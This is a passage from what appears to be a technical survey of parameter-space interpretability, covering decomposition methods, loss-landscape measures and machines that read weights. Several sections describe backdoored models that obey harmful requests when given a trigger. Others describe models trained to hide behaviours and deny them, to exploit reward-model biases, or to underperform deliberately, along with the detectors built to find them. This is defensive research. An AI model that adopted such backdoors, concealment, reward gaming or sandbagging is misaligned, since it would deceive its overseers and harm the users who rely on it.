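|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8 nats, the natural logarithm of 50,277. At 160 steps, the masked model does much worse than this because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens.

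Bushnaq and colleagues reply that interference lets an adversary with enough freedom wreck even a good decomposition, so robustness matters mainly for removals that someone might actually make. This justifies tolerating some damage, but it does not fit the results at 160 steps very well. The adversary had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts in the batch, so damage on this scale suggests a systematic fault. However, the adversary has tens of thousands of values to adjust and may still fit accidents of the 65,536 positions in the batch. Applying the same values to new texts would help distinguish these explanations. If the damage disappeared, interference would be a good explanation, and if it persisted, the decomposition would be wrong about which subcomponents are unimportant.

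The random masks are probably a better guide to practical removals than the adversary, and they raise the loss by only 0.13 nats. But the plan to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model depends on stronger guarantees. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that, and they expect better methods could make it substantially more robust.

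### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs with them at once. When each method used its standard training, VPD gave a smaller rise in loss for the same number of active units. The rise was also smaller for VPD when they counted active units per MLP, or active parameters, instead.

This comparison favours VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions and the standard transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. Each of the four transcoders could receive either the original model's activations ("clean input") or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders ("accumulated errors"). The researchers also trained some transcoders one layer at a time.

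| Method | Rise in loss in the setting used for training | Rise in loss in another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean input | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 with accumulated errors |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 on clean input |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings | |

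When the training objectives are matched, VPD no longer has a clear lead, and the best transcoders beat it in the setting they were trained for. These transcoders do much worse in other settings, which suggests that they learn to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. Such compensation is a failure of mechanistic faithfulness.

VPD's stability is an advantage, but part of it may come from its varied training. Each training step masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, which creates conditions similar to all three settings. The comparison would be fairer if the transcoders were trained on a mixture of the settings. It also covers only MLPs, not attention, where VPD has produced some of its most distinctive results.

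### Decomposing part of a larger model

Decomposing every matrix of a leading language model would take several orders of magnitude more computation, so researchers have made compromises to reach larger models. The sparse factorisation of Yan and colleagues covers every attention and MLP matrix of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has about 124 million parameters, but after the final adjustment the factors no longer add up to the original weights. An earlier application of SPD kept to the original weights but covered only one layer of the same model. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, no application of SPD had measured how well a decomposition withstands adversarial ablation.

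Another option is to explain the model's behavior on only some inputs. In 2025, Christensen and Riggs ran the standard method on isolated prompts. This reproduces the model's answers to those prompts, but it leaves the components partly arbitrary. Suppose the only input in the data is (1, 0), and a subcomponent should read the value 1 from it. Both V = (1, 0) and V = (1, 5) work. But on the new input (0, 1), they read 0 and 5, so removing the subcomponent could have no effect or a large one.

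Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, fix this by training on two streams of text. One contains the inputs they want to explain, and the other is a sample of the model's ordinary training text. The remainder Δ now holds everything the model does not need for the target inputs:

- On target text, the adversary may remove any part of Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves.
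- On other text, Δ stays in place, and the penalty on causal importance discourages the use of subcomponents. This limits how far they interfere with unrelated inputs.

The target for the four-layer model was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full one and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 nats on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. A divergence of 0.6 is still considerable, slightly more than that from changing a 50/50 prediction to 90/10. On English text, the reduced model tended to predict "the" by default.

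Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also matter outside CSS, so removing them all would damage the rest of the model. The researchers looked for ones that rarely matter elsewhere. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it harms the model's predictions on CSS and leaves its predictions on other languages almost unchanged.

Their largest model has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embedding. They decomposed it for only two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents. Some matter for only one of the two lines, and removing these erased that line's completion while changing predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. Removing subcomponents from a decomposition without the second stream had heavy side effects.

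Vigouroux and Sharkey then exchanged the associations by swapping the U vectors of a subcomponent specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and adjusting the lengths. They left the V vectors unchanged, so each subcomponent still responded to its old input but now wrote the other's output. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary programs, and its predictions for most other tokens hardly changed. The exchange worked for both pairs they tried.

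This is stronger evidence than reproducing the model's outputs, because training does not reward subcomponents for working after a swap. The edit is also more precise than the one for emoticons, although Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy targets. Knowledge that a model uses in many different sentences would need a much broader choice of target text.

The method leaves everything outside the target unexplained. The subcomponents it finds describe only how the original mechanisms act on the target text, so they may not match those of a full decomposition. If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the subcomponents may capture one and leave the other in Δ. Deleting the captured mechanism might then not stop the model from performing the task.

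## Directions in parameter space that matter and directions that do not

Researchers can study how the loss would change if a network's parameters moved, instead of dividing the parameters into pieces. They treat a network with d parameters as a point in d-dimensional space. The loss at every point forms a landscape, and training moves downhill through it. A direction in this space is a way of changing many parameters together in fixed proportions, such as raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount. On this view, the directions in which the loss rises are the meaningful units, and the network does not use the directions in which the loss stays level.

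### A minimum that is a curve

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If it should return its input unchanged, its squared error on an input of 1 is

L = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. The minimum is therefore a curve through points such as (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼), which is the rescaling symmetry in its simplest form. Two steps of equal length from (1, 1) have very different effects:

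- Raising both weights by 0.1 gives ab = 1.21 and a loss of 0.0441.
- Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 gives ab = 0.99 and a loss of 0.0001.

The curvature of the loss in a direction is its second derivative along that direction. At (1, 1), the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 0 in the second. A minimum with zero curvature in some direction is degenerate.

Degeneracy can come from the training data as well as from symmetries. If the first thermometer in the nine-parameter network had never been the colder one in training, many changes to the second neuron's weights would leave the training loss at zero. Because this degeneracy depends on the data, it can reveal something about what a particular network has learned.

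However, the size of the curvature can be misleading. At (2, ½) the steepest curvature is 8.5, about twice that at (1, 1), although the network computes the same function. At both points, only one of the two directions affects the loss.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by the volume of the region around the trained parameters where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

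| Loss near the minimum | Settings with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | a line of length 2√ε | ½ |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² | a strip with a width proportional to √ε | ½ |
| w⁴ | a line of length 2ε^¼ | ¼ |
| the same for every w | all of them | 0 |

At an ordinary minimum, where every direction has positive curvature, the learning coefficient λ is d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Free directions, along which the parameters can change without changing the loss, lower λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that a simple solution in singular learning theory is one with a small λ, even if it has many parameters.

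Nobody can calculate these volumes for a language model, so researchers estimate λ by sampling:

1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Take many small steps. Each combines a move downhill, some random noise and a weak pull back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the points visited, and compare it with the loss at w*.

The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss − loss at w*)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low losses. For a single weight with loss c·w², and ignoring the pull towards w*, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) whatever the value of c. A steeper valley keeps the samples closer to the bottom, and the two effects cancel. The estimate is therefore ½, as in the table.

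The coefficient is harder to estimate in real networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that if nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into a different valley, while a large value restricts its movement and makes the estimate noisier. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), sampler settings fixed on one network did not transfer to another, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, although the true coefficient cannot be.

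### One head and one kind of text

The sampler can also vary the weights of only one attention head, or measure the loss on only one kind of text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) does both throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer with 16 heads.

The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first, then separated. A clustering algorithm given only these curves grouped the heads by function, with induction heads in one group and previous-token heads in another. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with low coefficients. Heads with high coefficients had memorised more "multigrams", which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

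The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

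The coefficient showed the researchers where to look, but they needed ablations and example texts to find out what the head did. They also say they can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate in transformers, though they have reason to think the order of the heads is right.

### Susceptibilities

A single coefficient for each head and kind of text gives little detail. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a finer measure, the susceptibility, which relates one head to one token in its context:

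χ = −Cov(L_C, ℓ − L)

Here Cov is the covariance over sampled weights, ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and L_C is the rise in L when only the weights of head C vary. Up to a constant, χ is also the rate at which the expected value of L_C would change if the data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

Suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 nats. If they raise the loss on a particular token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Changes to the head that raise the average loss also make this prediction worse, so the head probably supports it. If the three versions instead lower the loss on the token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, χ is positive, and the head probably works against the prediction.

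Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities in a 3-million-parameter transformer with the same two-layer design, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns across heads that account for most of the differences between tokens.

| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Interpretation |
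|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads respond alike, mostly to where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | The induction circuit responds differently from the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly related to closing brackets |

In four models trained from different random starts, the second pattern separated all five heads of the known induction circuit from the other 11. This is a real success, because the method was given no description of induction. But the pattern accounts for very little of the variation, and the researchers could recognise it because earlier work had already identified the circuit. The third pattern included three heads that ablations had linked to brackets, and another whose role was unclear.

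Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure that nobody had listed in advance. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and connected tokens whose values were similar across heads. An algorithm then searched for groups of tokens with many connections to each other and few to other tokens. It found 510 groups that the researchers consider interpretable. One contains decimal points, and another contains full stops that end sentences. Opening brackets in mathematical functions and opening brackets in multiple-choice answers fall into different groups.

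Half of the groups matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M, and the groups remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups are therefore unlikely to have arisen by chance in one small model. However, the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the agreement may partly reflect patterns in that text rather than how each model processes them.

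### Memorised text and general skills

Curvature can also separate directions within a weight matrix. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used it to find the directions that a model relies on when it recites training text word for word.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp, because a small change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that this pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many examples. If each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others, each direction has an average curvature of only 0.1. A direction that every passage depends on, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. General mechanisms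 should therefore lie in directions with high average curvature, and memorised passages in flatter ones.

Storing the exact curvature of a weight matrix is impractical. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, and a table of second derivatives for every pair of weights would have a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC replaces this table with two tables of a million entries each. The method works like this:

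1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each matrix W, record the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs.
2. From these, calculate one table of how the input activations vary together and another of how the output gradients do.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of the activation table and uᵢ of the gradient table. The direction uᵢvⱼᵀ is a rank-one matrix, and its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.
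4. Write W as the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Keep the directions with the most curvature and set the other coefficients to zero.

The researchers edited two matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60 per cent of the total curvature. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of the text it should suppress, and with removing small singular values. The table shows how often each version continued a memorised passage exactly.

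| Version | Training text | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet was not trained on the quotations, and it suppressed them much less. Both other edits worked on them, which suggests that recitation of different texts depends on similar parts of the weights. The curvature edit still raised the loss on other text by about 0.18 nats, and Merullo and colleagues needed examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit.

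These results are weaker evidence for curvature itself, since the singular value edit did about as well on this model. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Before the curvature edit, the model gave the memorised label to 81.6 per cent of these images, and afterwards to only 3.5 per cent. It then gave the true label to 66.5 per cent of them, compared with 58.9 per cent after the singular value edit. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent.

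The language model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept after the curvature edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent relative to the original.

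Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic suffers because the model has memorised sums or because it calculates them in precise, rarely used directions. Average curvature would be low in both cases, so low average curvature shows only that few inputs depend on a direction, not that the direction is unimportant.

Two newer editing methods, *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026), change a model in low-curvature directions to protect its existing abilities. Whether this protects rare facts presumably depends on whether the data used to measure curvature includes them.

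### Sparse directions in gradients

Averages hide directions that matter for only a few inputs, so another option is to examine inputs separately. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) does this with a method called L3D. L3D takes the difference between the model's output on one example and its output on another, chosen at random, and calculates the gradient of that difference, which is how much a tiny change in each parameter would affect it. It then learns a set of directions such that combining a few of them approximates any one of these gradients.

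For example, suppose a network with four parameters has the gradients (2, 2, 0, 0), (−1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, −3) on three examples. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are enough to rebuild all three gradients, and each example needs only one of them. Chrisman and colleagues call such directions subnetworks. Subnetworks don't have to add up to the network's parameters, unlike the components found by ablation-based methods.

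In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five directions almost exactly parallel to the true ones. The rebuilt gradients still had an error of 19 per cent, which the researchers attribute to interference between features. In a deeper network that squares each of its five inputs, L3D found one subnetwork for each input, with an error of 32 per cent. Moving the parameters along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the matching output, though large moves began to affect others.

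The researchers also divided one attention block of an 8-million-parameter story-writing model into 100 subnetworks. One mattered most after "Thank", where it affected the prediction of "you", and another after phrases such as "Lily and", where a second name follows. Most of the 100 seemed to have a recognisable use, but the error was 40 per cent, and the researchers judged the uses by reading the top examples themselves.

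L3D relies on gradients, which describe only the effects of tiny parameter changes. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that gradients work as well as they do. They suspect that large models have more parameters than they need, which makes the landscape smoother around the trained point. They acknowledge that the method could fail for some circuits, or for models trained by a very different procedure.

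### What sensitivity leaves out

All these methods avoid some obstacles to reading raw weights. Rotating the residual stream rotates the directions with it and leaves distances unchanged, so it changes neither curvature nor λ. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change λ either, but it does change curvature and can affect estimates of λ, because the sampler's pull towards w* depends on distances between raw weights. The methods also don't require training a dictionary of features first. Studies of heads assume that a head is a sensible unit, but VPD showed one behaviour spread across several heads.

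The main objection is that a network's sensitivity to its parameters does not reveal what it computes. If the two-weight network had to double its input instead of copying it, the loss would be (ab − 2)², but the minimum would still be a curve and λ would still be ½.

Proponents answer that they can learn more by varying the data. Gordon and colleagues compare this to spectroscopy, in which chemists infer the structure of a molecule from the light it absorbs. They argue that a model's internal structure forms in response to patterns in its training text, so recording which parts respond to which patterns should reveal it. Wang and colleagues hope that such measurements, taken throughout training, may eventually replace detailed analysis of each head.

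This explains well when a part of the network matters and gives some evidence about the part's role, but it is less convincing about how the part works. If decimal points form their own group, we can infer that the model distinguishes them from full stops, but not how it does so. Researchers also have no table linking susceptibilities to algorithms, like the one chemists use to look up which bonds absorb which frequencies.

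In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested how well the two kinds of evidence agree. They used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, then measured the loss landscape around all 144 of the model's heads and MLPs at 154 points in training. At this scale, the usual sampler with standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this left the estimate with almost no information about the model. The researchers therefore sampled only where predictions stayed nearly the same.

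Changes in a component's total curvature tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. An estimate closer to λ, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component. It followed changes in causal effects across all the components, but it did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. Monitoring a known mechanism during training would therefore still require repeating the ablations.

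## Interpreting changes in weights, and machines that read weights

Developers rarely train a language model from nothing. They usually take an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Instead of explaining the whole of the new network, a researcher can subtract the old weights from the new ones and try to explain only the change. For each weight matrix, the weight difference is

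ΔW = W_after − W_before

The difference often has a simpler form than either matrix. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), W stays fixed and training adjusts only an adapter, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product BA the network adds to W. At rank one, BA is the outer product of two vectors, like one of VPD's subcomponents, so it takes far fewer numbers to store than W.

A small example of a rank-one update uses a matrix with two rows:

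before: (1, 0) and (0, 1)

change: (2, −2) and (1, −1)

after: (3, −2) and (1, 0)

All four weights have changed, and the new matrix shows no obvious pattern. But the change is the outer product of (2, 1) and (1, −1), so it adds (x₁ − x₂) times (2, 1) to the output. For the input (3, 1), it adds (4, 2), and the output goes from (3, 1) to (7, 3). For the input (1, 1), it adds nothing.

A task vector is a single list of the weight differences across an entire network. If the network had only this matrix, its task vector would be (2, −2, 1, −1). *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites earlier findings that such differences can be used to strengthen or suppress the abilities that fine-tuning affected.

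Another advantage of studying changes in weights is that researchers can know the right answer. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that it is easy to train a chosen behaviour into a model and then check whether a method can recover it. Nobody can do this for everything a large model learned in its original training.

However, an account of the change takes the original network for granted, including what x₁ and x₂ represent.

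### Directions in a weight difference

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, and the difference need not have a low rank. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore apply the singular value decomposition to ΔW and keep the strongest directions. Their method, WeightWatch, has three steps:

1. Take the 20 strongest output directions of the change in each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix.
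2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record how closely its activations align with each direction. This gives a normal range.
3. Flag any later text that falls outside the range, and widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method mainly on models with a hidden backdoor, which makes them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the triggered conversations, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, where the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", it caught only 67 per cent. They think this was because these words were common in the ordinary conversations. The method did much better with other trigger words.

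They also tested the method on models that developers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36 per cent of conversations about hazardous biology and computer security in another.

Decomposing the fine-tuned weights instead of the difference gave perfect detection for some models and close to chance for others. This supports the idea that a change in weights can be easier to interpret than a whole network.

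Finding out what a direction means still requires looking at the texts that activate it. To learn what three public models had picked up in fine-tuning, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through each and had a language model summarise the most extreme examples for each direction. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. Llama used them less than OLMo although it had more emoji directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour. This kind of audit can't reveal a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

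Researchers have also tried to learn about the training data from adapters alone. In *W2T* (2026), simple classifiers predicted attributes of the training images, such as facial features or the traits of bird species, from an adapter's weights. This shows that the weights contain information about these attributes, but not how the network uses it.

### Models trained to describe their own changes

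Goel and colleagues train a model to describe its weight difference in words. They first made 4,760 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to mention a particular topic only when a message starts with a secret code. They then trained a single extra adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that, with it attached, each would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100 versions.

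A second experiment used versions trained on news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

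Each adapter did very well on the kind of change it was trained on and was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter still worked when an invisible character replaced the three-digit code as the trigger. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code itself, it failed on all 100 test versions in each of five models. They suspect that working backwards from a learned trigger detector to its input is much harder than producing the behaviour the detector controls.

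In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained much broader generalisation with larger models and more varied training behaviours. They tested the method on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator made ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool.

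A harder case was a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 implanted behaviours, compared with two when Shenoy and colleagues questioned the model without it. It never revealed the aim behind them, which was to get high scores. The adapter correctly reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of its answers about two models, but it falsely reported something similar in 16 per cent of its answers about models that were not deliberately underperforming.

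### Reading the numbers or running the model

These adapters run inside the altered network, so they may be responding to its activations rather than its weights. Goel and colleagues leave open which of the two they use. *LoRAcles* describes a different design, in which a language model receives another model's adapter weights as input and answers questions about them. The language model also performs well on AuditBench, but it sometimes invents behaviours and reports only the most prominent changes.

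In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. Each adapter encoded a "skill", a document with instructions for a model on a certain kind of task, and the goal was to reconstruct the document from the adapter. They scored each reconstruction by the share of the original's key instructions it contained. As a control, they repeated each test with the adapter for a different skill.

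| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map from the weights to a writer | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Writer given words and instructions looked up from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Writer that runs the adapter and also sees the looked-up text | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The learned map in the first row does equally well in the control, where it is given the wrong adapter, so its apparent recovery of over a fifth of the instructions came mostly from writing what skill documents usually contain. The researchers estimate that it passed on about one bit of information from the weights, while just identifying one of the 11,000 skills used in training takes about 13 bits.

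Yet the weights did contain enough information to identify the skill, since a separate network matched all 37 test adapters to the right document among 237 candidates. Identifying an adapter's skill is therefore much easier than stating its contents. Even the best writer depended on adapters that had learned to store their document. On adapters trained only to follow the document's instructions, trained writers recovered 1 to 2 per cent of those instructions.

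### Giving a language model the weights as text

In 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could often tell what a small network does from a plain listing of its weights, though it had no special training for this. In November, Ahmed asked in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) whether such answers come from reasoning about the weights or from memory of well-known datasets. He tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude received every weight to three decimal places, but had no calculator and could not run the network.

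Some of Claude's answers depended on calculation. It used a running average stored in one network to work out that the network had stopped training after only three steps. By default, such an average starts at 1 and keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step, so if the new values are small, it is close to 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps. Claude also recognised that one set of networks had learned from greyscale images, although the prompt described the input as colour.

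When a network had been trained on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photographs in ten classes, Claude named the dataset with about 90 per cent confidence. But it also chose CIFAR-10 for networks trained on photographs of fast food. Claude said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy had been trained on photographs of animals. It correctly found that a "dark green" feature favoured one of the outputs, but it called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

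To separate Claude's reasoning from its memory, Ahmed changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. He moved the vehicles from their standard positions, 0, 1, 8 and 9, to 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the computation and the accuracy the same. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but it gave them the names that those positions have in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. Claude had therefore worked out the grouping from the weights but recalled the names from memory.

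In a second control, Ahmed shuffled the values within each of the network's arrays. Claude no longer found the split between vehicles and animals and lowered its confidence to 45 per cent, but it still guessed CIFAR-10 and did not detect the shuffling.

Ahmed ran most tests only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the original MIT experiments with Claude, running most questions several times and grading the answers by rules written in advance.

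| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Has this network been trained? | Recognised all 10 untrained networks |
| Which Atari game does it play? | Right in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which attention head copies earlier characters? | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| What kind of text did it learn from? | "English" in 15 of 15, though the three models had learned Python, romanised Japanese and English |
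| Which of two language models flatters its users? | Right in 6 of 6 attempts |

The pattern is similar to Ahmed's. Claude did well when the answer was a structure in the weights and relied on familiar guesses when asked about training data. The original study reported no successes in four attempts at the last question, so results for one reader may not apply to another.

A language model can calculate the output of a very small network step by step from its weights. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) asked a language model for the outputs of 24 tiny networks. It was always right when given the weights, but only 29 per cent of the time without them. When the researchers rewired the networks, its answers followed the new weights in all 24. It also generated more text for larger networks, as we would expect if it was carrying out the calculation.

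*Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that Astra could do this without tools only for networks of up to about 1,000 weights. With a calculator, it was accurate for every network tested, up to the largest at 38,401 weights. But it did just as well when given only the network's predictions and not its weights.

### Does a description make the parameters interpretable?

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't train a model to turn weights into interpretations, since the weights completely determine what a network does. The obvious objection is that people would then have to trust a second network that nobody understands.

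The argument for accepting descriptions from a machine that reads weights, even though the machine is itself opaque, is that people can test them. If it describes a model as mentioning basketball whenever a message begins with a certain code, anyone can try the code with a hundred new questions. If the predictions are right, it doesn't matter how the machine arrived at the description. The language models that write rules for single weights are just as opaque, and people can test those rules on new text.

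But such a test covers only what the description includes. Someone with the list of 16 behaviours from the reward-model case could confirm each one and still not know that 36 others were missing. Researchers can measure how often a reader misses behaviours they implanted, but a behaviour that arose by accident, or that someone deliberately hid, may be harder to find. We would need to know what a reader can detect to know when to trust it if it reports nothing.

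In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They trained it on networks with harmless faults, then tested whether it could detect backdoors. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the standard backdoors, it also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. They found that a simple classifier applied to the language model's early layers separated backdoored from clean networks nearly as well as its final layers did. They conclude that the model detects statistical side effects of a backdoor rather than the mechanism. It did worse on backdoors that take a different route through the network.

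Accurate prediction also does not show that a description interprets a model's parameters, because a description can predict the model's behaviour perfectly without assigning a function to any of them. Astra's success without seeing the weights suggests that some apparent weight reading produces only descriptions of this kind. To interpret parameters, a description has to specify which weights are responsible for a behaviour and what would happen if they changed. Claude's answers about copying heads come closest to this. A person can check them by multiplying the head's matrices, as Elhage and colleagues did, instead of trusting Claude.

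Editing the weights can test such claims, but a successful edit may not confirm them. Takehi and colleagues let Astra run a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on practice problems. Astra traced the model's repetitive output to a direction that two of its MLPs write to. Removing that direction from 0.016 per cent of the weights raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. In Kundu's replication, Claude left that direction unchanged and edited only the final normalisation and the logits of two tokens, and the score rose from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Both edits raised the score, so the improvement alone can't show that Astra's diagnosis was right.

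## Whether a network has one correct division into parts

Parameter decomposition also has to choose between rival accounts of the same network, because there are infinitely many ways to write its weights as a sum. The case for thinking that one of these ways is correct has three steps:

1. Training writes mechanisms into the weights.
2. Different mechanisms act on different inputs.
3. A division that matches which weights the network uses on which inputs will therefore recover the mechanisms.

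Small networks give some support to the claim about training. Networks trained on modular addition have rotations in their weights that nobody specified. But training rewards correct outputs whether or not the network has separable parts, and it can produce quite different algorithms for the same task.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge assuming both that real networks have mechanisms and that different mechanisms act on different inputs. Only about 2 per cent of the subcomponents in their decomposition matter at an average position, which fits the second assumption. However, they trained the decomposition to keep that number low, so the figure is not independent evidence. Some subcomponents, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, matter almost everywhere. If a network used two mechanisms on every input, researchers could not distinguish them by recording when the network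 uses each one.

Even if both assumptions hold, the conclusion follows only if a single division fits the pattern of use. Most of the evidence concerns this condition.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the term to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers use. To test for this, they chose networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations.

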